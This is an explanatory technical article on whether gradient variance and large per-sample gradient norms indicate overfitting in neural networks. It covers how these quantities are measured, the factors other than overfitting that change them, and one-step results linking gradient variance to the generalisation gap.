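# Gradient variance and generalisation: whether large per-sample gradient norms signal overfitting in neural networks

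## Per-sample gradients and overfitting: the background

A neural network learns from labelled examples, and a loss function measures how badly it does on each one. Gradient descent changes the network's parameters (the weights on its connections) in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. The training algorithm finds that direction by averaging one vector per example. Each vector, called a per-sample gradient, is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to all the parameters. Per-sample gradients differ in length. They also differ in direction, so a step that lowers the loss on one example may raise it on another.

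Researchers have looked for a sign of overfitting in the differences between per-sample gradients. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples but stalls or gets worse on new ones. If the gradients vary widely, each training step depends heavily on which examples happen to be in the training set, and a network that depends so much on its particular training examples should do worse on other data. A reliable sign of this kind would be useful because it would need only the training data, whereas the usual check for overfitting requires holding back labelled examples that could have been used for training.

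### Loss, generalisation gap and overfitting

Let θ be the parameters and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss on the i-th of n training examples. The training loss L(θ) is the mean of the ℓᵢ. The per-sample gradients are gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(θ), and their mean ḡ is the gradient of L. Few people compute ḡ exactly, because that takes a pass through the whole training set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it by averaging the gradients of a mini-batch of B randomly chosen examples, and uses that estimate to take a step. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

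Networks are trained to a low training loss so that they will perform well on unseen examples, and the generalisation gap measures how much worse they do on those than on the training examples. For classification, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the gap as the difference between the true risk and the empirical error. The true risk is the probability of misclassifying a fresh example from the same source, and the empirical error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. Experimenters cannot observe the true risk, so they estimate it on a test set. They can also compute the gap in loss instead of error, and the two versions can disagree. For example, when a network grows more confident in the same few mistakes, its test loss rises while its test error stays constant.

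In the narrow sense, overfitting is a phase of training in which the training loss still falls but performance on unseen data does not improve. Some authors call any large gap between training and test loss overfitting, but only the narrow sense helps in deciding when to stop training. Suppose the training loss is 0.50 and the test loss 0.60 after 20 passes through the data, and they are 0.10 and 0.40 after 40 passes. The gap has tripled, but the network performs better on new data. If another 20 passes lower the training loss to 0.02 and raise the test loss to 0.45, the network has begun to overfit.

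Early stopping means ending training when performance on unseen data is expected to be best, usually by monitoring the loss on a held-out validation set. It keeps the network from fitting its training data completely. As Belkin (2021) notes in *Fit without fear*, this acts as a form of regularisation, which means restraining the fit in a way that is meant to help with new data.

Fitting every training example exactly is known as interpolation. Statisticians traditionally regarded it as a symptom of overfitting, and a popular textbook that Belkin cites warns that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. Large neural networks, however, often interpolate and still do well on new data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. They also argue that the gap between training and test error is, on its own, a poor measure of harm in such cases. Suppose the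 labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier would err on 10 per cent of new examples. Any network with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however good it is and however much data it has had.

### The size of gradients and their spread

The size of per-sample gradients and their spread are different quantities. The standard measure of spread is the gradient variance, tr Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure. It is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, which equals the mean squared distance of the per-sample gradients from their average.

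To see how it relates to size, write each gradient as the average plus a deviation, gᵢ = ḡ + (gᵢ − ḡ), then take the squared length and average over the examples. The cross term 2ḡ·(gᵢ − ḡ) vanishes, because deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is

mean of ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ.

The mean squared length of the per-sample gradients is the squared length of their average plus their variance, which measures the deviations that cancel in averaging. For example, if a training set has two examples with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each gradient has squared length 9. Their average is (0, 0), so all 9 units are variance and full gradient descent would not move. If the second gradient were (3, 0) instead, the lengths would be the same, but the average would be (3, 0) and the variance zero. All 9 units would then come from the average, and full gradient descent would step in the direction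 both examples share.

At a minimum of the training loss the average gradient is zero, so late in training the mean squared norm of the per-sample gradients nearly equals their variance. Early in training the two can differ greatly, and large per-sample gradients may mean only that the network has not yet fit the training data well.

A third quantity, the mini-batch gradient noise, is the variance of the averaged gradient that SGD steps along. For a batch of B randomly drawn examples, it is about tr Σ/B. Doubling the batch therefore halves the noise, as Faghri and colleagues saw in their measurements, even though the per-sample gradients have not changed. Training software commonly logs the length of the batch gradient, which combines the mean gradient with this noise. Its expected square is about ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ/B. In the two-example case above, the logged length would be zero for a batch holding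 both examples.

### What makes one example's gradient large

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into a vector of probabilities p. The label is a vector y with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In terms of the logits, cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, minus the logit of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the k-th logit is pₖ − yₖ. The vector of these derivatives, p − y, is called the residual.

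The chain rule supplies the rest. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix whose K rows hold the derivatives of each logit with respect to all the parameters. Then

g = Jᵀ(p − y).

A per-sample gradient is the product of a residual and a Jacobian. The residual measures how wrong the network is on the example, and the Jacobian measures how sensitive its outputs on that example are to small changes in the parameters. For squared loss, the residual is the difference between output and target, up to a constant. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) applies the same interpretation to hidden layers, where a Jacobian entry is the sensitivity of one output to a change in the input of one hidden unit.

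Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, use this factorisation to examine when the residual p − y alone is enough to estimate the relative size of per-sample gradients. If the gradients of the different logits are roughly perpendicular, and similar in size across logits and examples, the length of p − y is approximately proportional to the length of the whole gradient. Their experiments suggest that this approximation becomes accurate after a few passes through the data. However, it only supports comparisons between examples within one network at one time, because sensitivities may differ between networks and change during training.

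In the last layer the product becomes especially simple. That layer multiplies a feature vector z, the output of the layer below, by a weight matrix, and the gradient with respect to the matrix is the residual times the features. As Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, where they use the formula to choose which examples are worth labelling, its length is exactly

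‖p − y‖ × ‖z‖.

Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with length 0.37. If the feature vector has length 10, the last-layer gradient has length 3.7. After more training, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the gradient shrinks to 0.24 if the feature vector's length is unchanged. If the third class were correct instead, the original probabilities would give a gradient of length 11.6. The residual's length cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, which it approaches as the network becomes certain of a wrong class, but the features and the Jacobian have no fixed upper bound.

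According to *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018), the last layer's gradients are also a fair guide to the gradient norm of the whole network. The paper derives an upper bound on the full norm and concludes that the final classification layer captures most of the norm's variation between examples.

The gradient depends on the target through the residual, so changing the target can reverse which images have the larger gradients in the same network. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compared images of the kind a network had been trained on with unfamiliar ones. When they used the network's top prediction as the label, the familiar images had smaller last-layer gradients. They expected this because training lowers the cross-entropy, and with it the gradients, of most familiar images. When they used a uniform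 distribution over all classes as the target, the familiar images had larger gradients, because a confident prediction is far from uniform. A large gradient norm is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which loss and target were used to compute it.

### Why the idea looks backwards

The factorisation is a problem for the claim that large gradients signal overfitting. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives a clear case of memorisation. It replaced the true labels of a training set with random ones, and standard networks still reached zero training error. Because the random labels carried no information about the inputs, test error was no better than chance, which made the generalisation gap about as large as it can be.

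Training such a network usually continues past zero training error, which requires only that the correct label have the highest probability, and pushes that probability towards 1. Once the cross-entropy on an example is down to 0.01, the residual has a length of at most about 0.014, a hundredth of its maximum. As Belkin points out, cross-entropy reaches zero only when the logits are infinite, so the residual never vanishes, but it can get arbitrarily close to zero. If the sensitivities stay bounded, every per-sample gradient shrinks with its residual, and the mini-batch variance falls too. Belkin calls this fall near interpolation "automatic variance reduction". A model too small to fit all its examples keeps a variance above zero however long it trains. On this reasoning, a network that has memorised everything has much smaller gradients than one that could not.

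However, the argument from vanishing residuals depends heavily on the condition about sensitivities. A residual of 0.3 with a sensitivity of 10 gives a gradient of about 3, and so does a residual of 0.01 with a sensitivity of 300. If fitting the last, hardest examples makes the network's outputs far more sensitive to its parameters, gradients can stay large, or grow, while the loss falls. Overfitting can also begin long before interpolation, when many residuals are still sizeable. And two networks with the same training loss have broadly similar residuals, so a difference between their gradients would have to come largely from sensitivity or from a few badly fitted examples, either of which might plausibly be related to performance on new data. The argument therefore rules out the simple rule that large gradients mean overfitting and small ones mean none, but it does not rule out every connection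 between gradient size and overfitting.

### Three claims

"Large gradients signal overfitting" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The first is the claim that, among finished networks trained in different ways on the same data, those with larger gradient variance have wider generalisation gaps. A generalisation measure is a number, computed without held-out data, that is meant to rank networks by their generalisation gap. Much of the interest in using gradient variance as such a measure goes back to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which found that gradient variance rose with the gap among networks trained to about the same loss. The best-known alternative is sharpness, which is how fast the training loss rises when one perturbs the parameters; a minimum with low sharpness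 is called flat. Sharpness is related to the sensitivity in the factorisation, but it concerns the loss over the whole training set, while sensitivity concerns the outputs on a single example.

Another claim is that some change in the gradients during a single run marks when the network begins to overfit, so training could be stopped there without a validation set. Ranking finished networks at equal loss cannot establish this, because within a run the loss keeps falling and the residuals shrink with it. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, propose a rule that picks the point in training when the last layer's gradient is smallest, but they present their experiments as illustrative. Their rule also uses the norm of a batch-averaged gradient, which could be small even when the per-sample gradients are large, because opposing gradients cancel.

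The remaining claim is that examples with unusually large gradients are the ones the network has memorised or will have to memorise. Memorisation is defined independently of gradients. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, 2026) defines it as a prediction on a training example that depends on that example having been in the training set, and estimates it by comparing networks trained with and without the example. Mislabelled and atypical examples are especially prone to it. The factorisation suggests that whether such examples have unusually large gradients depends on the stage of training. Early on, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" has a residual near the maximum if the network has already learned to recognise cats. Once the network has memorised the wrong label, the residual is close to zero, and only an unusually high sensitivity could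 still make the example's gradient stand out.

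## Measuring gradient variance, and what changes it besides overfitting

All three claims rest on comparing per-sample gradients, which standard training software does not report. The software computes gradients by backpropagation, working backwards from the loss through the layers. *Per-example Gradients* (Roulet and Agarwala, 2026) explains that this procedure keeps the examples in a batch separate until its last operation, which sums their contributions to each weight. The software therefore never stores the individual gradients. For a batch of 128 examples and a network with 10 million parameters, storing them would mean holding 1.28 billion numbers in memory instead of 10 million. Processing the examples one at a time avoids this memory use but is slow.

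### Exact norms from a single backward pass

Often only the length of each gradient matters, and that is much cheaper to compute. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, gives a method for layers that multiply an input vector h by a weight matrix W, so that the output is z = hW. Let δ be the vector of derivatives of one example's loss with respect to z. The derivative with respect to the weight in row k and column l is then hₖδₗ, and the sum of the squares of all these entries factorises:

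‖∇_W ℓ‖² = ‖h‖² × ‖δ‖².

Training already computes both vectors, h in the forward pass and δ in the backward pass. If h = (1, 2, 2) and δ = (0.3, −0.4), their lengths are 3 and 0.5, so the gradient for the six weights has length 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The last-layer formula in the previous section is the special case where δ is the residual. The squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of the squared lengths for all layers.

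For m examples and n layers of width p, backpropagation takes on the order of mnp² operations, and Goodfellow's method adds only about mnp, which is negligible at a width of 1,000. Running backpropagation separately for each example would roughly double the arithmetic, but in practice it takes far more than twice as long because the hardware is efficient only when it processes many examples at once.

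The gradient variance is the average of the squared per-sample gradient norms minus the squared norm of the mean gradient. Computed from a batch of n examples, it comes out slightly too small, because the batch mean lies closer to the batch's gradients than the true mean does. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects this, as for any sample variance.

The product formula fails when a layer uses the same weights several times per example. A convolutional network slides one set of weights across an image, and a transformer applies the same matrices to every token (a word or piece of a word). The example's gradient is then a sum of terms, one for each position, and its norm depends on how much those terms cancel. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) computes the per-sample gradients themselves for such layers, using the same forward and backward quantities.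 Batch normalisation rescales each example's activations using the mean and spread of the whole batch, so one example's loss depends on the other examples and its gradient is no longer entirely its own.

Recent software has made exact statistics more practical for large models. Roulet and Agarwala used JAX, a library that can vectorise gradient computations over the examples in a batch. They tested it with a variant of Adam, a widely used optimiser, that averages the squares of the per-sample gradients coordinate by coordinate. Summing these averages over the coordinates gives the mean squared norm. On a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, the variant's peak memory was almost the same as Adam's, because backpropagation in a transformer already stores activations for every token, and that space can briefly hold per-sample gradients instead. Across seven benchmark tasks, the extra time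 and memory were modest for the three transformers. For the other networks, memory use at most doubled, but some ran much more slowly.

### Estimating the variance from two batch sizes

A method in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) takes less compute because it doesn't require per-sample gradients. The expected squared length of a gradient from a batch of size B is ‖ḡ‖² + tr Σ/B, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to solve for both ‖ḡ‖² and tr Σ.

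Suppose the average squared length is 5 for batches of 32 and 2 for batches of 512. The mean gradient contributes equally to both figures, so the difference of 3 comes entirely from noise:

tr Σ = (5 − 2) / (1/32 − 1/512) ≈ 102.

The noise at batch size 512 is then 102/512, or 0.2, which leaves 1.8 for the squared length of the mean gradient. At batch size 32 the noise is 102/32, or 3.2, and adding the 1.8 gives the original 5.

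In large training runs, both measurements take almost no extra computation. These runs usually split each batch over many processors, which compute gradients for their own shares and then average them. With 16 processors handling 32 examples each, the gradient lengths before averaging give the measurement for 32 examples, and the length after averaging gives the one for 512.

A single pair of measurements is noisy, and the noise can distort the estimate of ‖ḡ‖² proportionally far more than the estimate of tr Σ. Suppose that late in training tr Σ is still 102 but ‖ḡ‖² has fallen to 0.05. The expected squared lengths are now 3.25 and 0.25. If the larger batch happens to give 0.20 instead, the estimate of tr Σ rises by only 2 per cent, but the estimate of ‖ḡ‖² becomes slightly negative, which is impossible for a squared length. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep a moving average of each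 estimate over many steps. These averages lag behind sudden changes, which matters if the aim is to detect when a run begins to overfit. In the image-classification runs in *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the moving average effectively covers about 200 measurements.

McCandlish and colleagues defined the gradient noise scale, tr Σ/‖ḡ‖², to predict how large a batch can usefully be. It is about 57 in the first example above. When the batch size equals the noise scale, noise and the mean gradient contribute equally to the expected squared length of the batch gradient. With much smaller batches, each step is mostly noise, and with much larger ones, additional examples barely improve the step.

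Gray, Tiwari and colleagues found in 2024 that the per-sample gradients of a transformer's normalisation layers are enough to predict the noise scale of the whole network. These layers typically have only one or two vectors of parameters, compared with the large matrices in neighbouring layers, so their gradients take up little memory. According to Aach and colleagues, the method needs custom GPU code. The noise scale is also a ratio, so a change in it could come from either the variance or the mean gradient.

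### One name for several quantities

Papers define "gradient variance" differently, which can create large apparent differences even with a perfect estimator. Faghri and colleagues report the variance of the mini-batch gradient, averaged over all coordinates. Multiplying this by the number of parameters and the batch size, 128, gives tr Σ. Their variance reached 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but stayed below 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes. They estimate that the CIFAR-10 network had three parameters per training image, or roughly 150,000 in total, while the ImageNet network had about 11 million. Converted to tr Σ, the variance is about 1,900 on CIFAR-10 and at most 1,400 on ImageNet, so nearly all of the hundredfold difference disappears.

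Yun (2025), in *Insights from Gradient Dynamics*, tracks a "gradient standard deviation" that measures the spread of the entries within one gradient vector, not the variation between examples. Since those entries average close to zero, it is roughly the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of parameters. It fell steadily while three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). However, it fell in some layers and rose in others, so a measurement on the last layer can move in the opposite direction to one on the whole network.

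Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, use yet another statistic, the variance of the gradient's length within an epoch. It is blind to direction. The gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0) from the previous section show how far apart these definitions can be:

| Quantity | Used by | Value for batches of one example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the covariance, tr Σ | McCandlish and colleagues | 9 |
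| Variance averaged over coordinates | Faghri and colleagues | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of the entries of one gradient | Yun | 2.1 |
| Variance of the gradient's length | Coakley and Gundersen | 0 |
| Gradient noise scale, tr Σ/‖ḡ‖² | Aach and colleagues | infinite |

For language models, researchers also have to decide what counts as an example. Aach and colleagues measure batches in tokens, so a noise scale of 500 sequences would become 500,000 tokens if each sequence held 1,000. Roulet and Agarwala describe a "per-token" statistic that takes little compute, but they caution that its components are not the gradients of the individual tokens' losses, because a transformer mixes information between tokens.

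### Confident predictions and rescaled weights

Even with a fixed definition, the variance can change for reasons unrelated to overfitting, such as predictions becoming more confident. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The residual's length is 0.0105. If the probability rises to 0.9999, the length falls to 0.000105. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, but the residual shrinks by a factor of 100 and its square by a factor of 10,000.

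Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1.68 would be enough to do this, because it would raise the correct logit's lead over the others from 6.8 to 11.4. This rescaling cannot change which class has the highest score for any image, in the training set or outside it. It also makes the outputs 1.68 times as sensitive to the earlier layers, so those layers' gradients shrink about sixtyfold instead of a hundredfold.

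Comparing networks at equal training loss removes much of this effect, but not all of it. Suppose one network gives every training example a loss of 0.01, and another gives 99.9 per cent of them a loss of 0.0001 and the rest a loss of 9.9. Both have a mean loss of 0.01. In the second network, the few badly fitted examples have residuals close to the maximum of √2, so the mean squared residual is about 0.002, compared with 0.00011 in the first. If sensitivities are equal, the second network's mean squared gradient is 18 times as large because it has failed to fit a few examples, perhaps mislabelled ones, which does not suggest overfitting.

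Rescaling the weights changes gradients without changing any output at all. Many networks follow a layer of weights with a normalisation step, which divides the layer's outputs by their own spread. Doubling the weights doubles both the outputs and their spread, so the normalised values remain the same. The loss therefore satisfies L(αW) = L(W) for every positive α, if one ignores the tiny constant that such steps add to avoid dividing by zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

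α ∇L(αW) = ∇L(W).

With α = 2, doubling the layer's weights halves its gradient and reduces its contribution to tr Σ to a quarter. The network's predictions on training and test data stay the same, so its generalisation gap does too.

This happens during ordinary training too. The loss does not change when W is stretched, so its gradient is perpendicular to W. By Pythagoras's theorem, a gradient step with learning rate ε therefore always lengthens W, adding ε²‖∇L‖² to ‖W‖². As the weights grow, the gradients shrink. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, counteracts this growth. Two runs with different weight decay can thus have different gradient variance just because their weights differ in length.

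Rescaling the weights can also leave the outputs unchanged in networks without normalisation. If the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10. The first layer's gradient becomes a tenth as large, and the gradient for the second layer's weights becomes ten times as large. If each contributed 1 to the gradient variance before, they contribute 0.01 and 100 afterwards.

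Rescaling the weights affects the noise scale less. If every layer is normalised and all their weights double, tr Σ and ‖ḡ‖² both fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio can still change when layers are rescaled by different factors, because it combines layers with different amounts of noise. Dividing by ‖ḡ‖² also makes the noise scale depend heavily on the learning rate.

### Learning rate and the length of training

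McCandlish and colleagues demonstrated this dependence in an image classifier trained on photographs of house numbers and a language model trained on Billion Word, a large text collection. Early in training, they cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. They kept the ratio low for half an epoch in the classifier and a hundredth of an epoch in the language model. The noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Overfitting is a poor explanation for such a large, quick and easily reversed change.

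A one-parameter model shows where the factor comes from. Let the loss be a parabola with curvature c and its minimum at zero, so that the mean gradient at position x is cx, and let the per-sample gradients have variance σ². Noise keeps SGD with learning rate ε and batch size B from settling at the minimum. For small ε, the average of x² levels off at about εσ²/(2cB), so the squared mean gradient averages cεσ²/(2B). Dividing σ² by this gives a noise scale of 2B/(cε). If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the parameter stays closer to the minimum, where the mean gradient is small, and the noise scale becomes 16 times larger even though the gradient variance is unchanged.

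Aach and colleagues found the same dependence in newer networks, across 433 training runs that included language models and image generators. For one language model with a fixed batch size, multiplying the learning rate by 8 and by 16 changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. When they chose the best learning rate for each batch size, the noise scale followed similar curves even though the batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. They stored tr Σ and ‖ḡ‖² separately for every run, so other researchers can check which of the two changed.

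Faghri and colleagues study the variance itself. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an 8-layer residual network (ResNet8) on CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer one (ResNet18) on ImageNet. Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcut connections. ResNet8 had no batch normalisation, so its per-sample gradients are well defined. Every 500 steps, they froze the network, drew 50 batches and computed the variance of the batch gradients. For ImageNet, they did this every 1,000 steps with 10 batches. They cut the learning rate of the residual networks tenfold twice during training. On CIFAR-10, they made these cuts after 40,000 and 60,000 of the 80,000 steps.

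On MNIST, the variance fell throughout training and ended below 10⁻⁸. This is expected when residuals approach zero, and the cross-entropy ended under 0.005. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the variance rose, especially after the cuts in the learning rate. Faghri and colleagues suggest that each example's gradient becomes more distinctive as training goes on. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a longer account of the same experiments, makes the slightly weaker claim that the variance rose "for most of the training".

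These results do not support the simple rule that variance rises with overfitting, because the variance was lowest in the network that fit its training data almost perfectly. The rise on the other two datasets suggests that something besides shrinking residuals affects the variance in larger problems, but the experiments do not show whether the cause is higher sensitivity or a few badly fitted examples. The curves plot variance against training steps rather than against the generalisation gap, and each comes from a single run.

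They are also weak evidence about the learning rate, because the cuts came late, when the networks were closer to a minimum anyway. Better evidence comes from hundreds of random features models that Faghri and colleagues trained, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. There they varied the learning rate between runs, and larger learning rates again went with lower variance. (A remark in the paper that deep networks behaved in the opposite way is hard to reconcile with its abstract and with the rises after each cut.)

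The same models provide more direct evidence that a factor can influence generalisation without visibly changing the gradient variance. A second network, the "teacher", generated the labels. Only the learning rate and the ratio of the trained network's width to the number of training examples affected the variance. The teacher's width made no visible difference, although test error in such models usually depends on how wide the trained network is relative to the teacher.

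Faghri and colleagues also measured a normalised variance, which they found tracked training speed better than the raw variance did. They define it as the variance divided by the mean square of the gradient. That ratio cannot exceed 1, because the mean square includes the variance, but they report values above 1 on ImageNet and interpret them as noise stronger than the gradient. They therefore probably plotted something closer to the variance divided by the squared mean, which is the noise scale divided by the batch size. The plotted values stayed below 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and rose during training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

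Measures of this kind rise even in runs with little or no overfitting. On Billion Word, McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 1,000 tokens early in training and 150,000 on average over the run, and they note that their larger datasets were big enough to prevent overfitting. Aach and colleagues saw the noise scale grow in language models trained on 20 billion tokens from a collection of 100 billion, so few examples were likely repeated. The mean gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the ratio of variance to squared mean gradient grows even if the variance is constant.

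Gradient variance can grow without any training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) describes an experiment that moved the weights of a ResNet50 away from their initial values in random directions and measured the mini-batch variance at 50 distances. The variance increased with distance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Random moves don't fit any data, so memorisation cannot explain the increase. Training does not move weights randomly, so the effect there may be larger or smaller. But weights usually move further from their initial values as training continues, so distance may partly explain a rise in variance late in a run.

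### Architecture and task

The task a network is trained on can matter more than any of these settings. McCandlish and colleagues trained a classifier and an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the same photographs of house numbers. Averaged over training, the noise scale was about 4,000 images for the classifier and 2 for the autoencoder. Model size seems to matter much less within one type of network. Aach and colleagues compared language models with between 22 million and 1 billion parameters and found similar noise scales at equal training loss. The larger models ended with higher noise scales mainly because they reached a lower loss.

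Different types of network are harder to compare, as Coakley and Gundersen's study shows. They trained many networks 100 times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They also recorded the length of the gradient for two of the networks over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. One was ResNet110, a convolutional network with 1.7 million parameters. The other was a vision transformer (ViT), which has 86 million parameters and processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

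During the first 25 epochs, the transformer's gradients were about three times as long as ResNet110's. Both lengths then settled near 0.5. The variance of the length within an epoch started much higher in ResNet110, but fell sharply in both networks over the first ten epochs. These patterns varied little between seeds, so the early difference between the networks is not due to one unusual run.

The final gradients had about the same norm, but ResNet110 averaged 93.6 per cent accuracy on test images and the transformer 78.6 per cent. The transformer's accuracy also varied nearly twice as much between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points against 0.17). Coakley and Gundersen concluded that the variance of the gradient norm did not by itself explain this difference in variation between seeds.

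The comparison is a useful warning against interpreting gradient lengths across architectures, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture. ResNet110 was trained using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay, while the transformer was trained using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay, and each of these choices can change the gradients. The statistic also differs from tr Σ, because two networks with equally steady gradient lengths may differ greatly in how much gradient direction varies across examples.

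## How gradient variance widens the generalisation gap in a single training step

Gradient variance can change for many reasons besides overfitting, but it also has a direct mathematical link to the generalisation gap. Roberts (2018) showed in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* that a single step of gradient descent lowers the training loss more than the test loss, on average by an amount proportional to the gradient variance. The difference arises because the training loss is measured on the same examples used to compute the step.

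### The gap after one step

Let G be the mean gradient over the data distribution, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the per-sample gradients over the same distribution. A training set of N random examples has mean gradient ḡ = G + e, where e is the sampling error. Over all possible training sets, e averages to zero and has mean squared length tr Σ/N, just as the noise in a mini-batch of B examples has mean squared length tr Σ/B. The test set has mean gradient h = G + e′, where the sampling error e′ is independent of e.

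Gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηḡ. If the step is small, each loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that change. The training loss therefore changes by −η ḡ·ḡ and the test loss by −η h·ḡ. In the test product, (G + e′)·(G + e), every term containing an error averages to zero, which leaves ‖G‖². In the training product both factors contain the same error, so the term e·e remains, and it averages tr Σ/N. The expected changes are

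test loss: −η‖G‖²

training loss: −η‖G‖² − η tr Σ/N.

The gap therefore widens by η tr Σ/N.

*Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"* reaches the same result by counting pairs of examples. The squared length of ḡ is the average of the dot products gᵢ·gⱼ over all N² pairs of training examples. These dot products average ‖G‖² for pairs of different examples and ‖G‖² + tr Σ for the N pairs that match an example with itself. Those N pairs make up 1/N of the total, which gives the extra tr Σ/N. Each training example's gradient makes up 1/N of the step and lowers that example's own loss, which doesn't happen for a test example because its gradient isn't part of the step.

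If η is 0.1, N is 1,000, tr Σ is 500 and ‖G‖² is 1, the test loss falls by 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the training loss by 0.1 × (1 + 500/1,000) = 0.15, so the gap widens by 0.05. If ‖G‖² then drops to 0.01, as might happen once the network has learned most of what the examples have in common, the test loss falls by 0.001 and the training loss by 0.051. The gap still widens by 0.05, but 98 per cent of the improvement on the training set does not extend to new data.

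The result also covers mini-batches. If SGD uses 100 of the 1,000 examples in the first case, the loss on those 100 falls by 0.1 × (1 + 500/100) = 0.60. The loss on the other 900 falls by 0.10, as it does on test examples, so the average fall over the training set is again 0.15. The gap widens by 0.05 per step whatever the batch size. (Over several steps the batch size does matter, and Roberts argues that SGD has less of a bias towards overfitting than full-batch descent.)

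Neither numerical case is overfitting in the narrow sense, because the test loss still falls in both. The formula can describe a widening gap but not a rising test loss, because −η‖G‖² is never positive.

However, the derivation ignores terms in η², which can matter. If the loss in the second case has a curvature of 1 in every direction, these terms add ½ × 0.1² × 0.51, or about 0.0026, to the expected test loss. This is larger than the fall of 0.001, so the expected test loss rises. Nearly all of the 0.51 comes from the variance, so variance can directly harm test performance when steps are too large.

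Large steps can also reverse the effect on the gap. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a regression with one training example, whose input mixes an informative coordinate with many irrelevant ones. When there are 1,000 irrelevant coordinates and the informative one has 100 times the variance of each, the best single step lowers the test error from 1 to 0.09 but raises the training error from 1 to 81, because the prediction for the training example overshoots its label of 1, reaching 10. A much smaller step would lower both errors, and the training error by more, as Roberts's formula predicts.

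### How much of the improvement carries over

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, divide the expected fall in test loss by the expected fall in training loss. They call the result the one-step generalisation ratio. From the two formulas above, it is

R = ‖G‖² / (‖G‖² + tr Σ/N).

R is 0.67 in the first numerical case and 0.02 in the second. R also equals N/(N + S), where S is the gradient noise scale, tr Σ/‖G‖². S is 500 in the first case and 50,000 in the second. When S equals the number of training examples, N, half of the improvement carries over to new data.

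Liu and colleagues break this ratio down by parameter. They define the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of parameter j as

rⱼ = (mean of its gradient)² / (variance of its gradient),

where both the mean and the variance are over the data distribution. The GSNR is high when most examples agree on which way to move the parameter. Their main formula is

R = 1 − (1/N) Σⱼ Wⱼ / (rⱼ + 1/N).

Here Σⱼ sums over parameters, and Wⱼ is the share of the expected fall in training loss that comes from changing parameter j. If every parameter in the first case has a GSNR of 1/500, or 0.002, the sum is 1/(0.002 + 0.001) = 333, and R is again 0.67. A useful GSNR can be far below 1. With 1,000 training examples, a GSNR of 0.001 is enough for half of a parameter's contribution to carry over to the test loss.

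The shares Wⱼ matter when a single number summarises a whole network. *Cockpit* (2021), a debugging tool for neural network training, reports the unweighted average of the GSNR over all parameters, and Liu and colleagues plot the same average. This average gives a parameter that barely affects the loss as much weight as one that accounts for most of the improvement.

Estimating the GSNR from a single training set also introduces a bias. Liu and colleagues use the training gradient ḡ in place of G, which is reasonable if N is large enough. But the expected squared length of ḡ exceeds that of G by tr Σ/N. In the second numerical case it is 0.51 instead of 0.01, which makes the estimated signal-to-noise ratio 51 times too high. The estimate is least accurate when very little of the training improvement carries over to test data.

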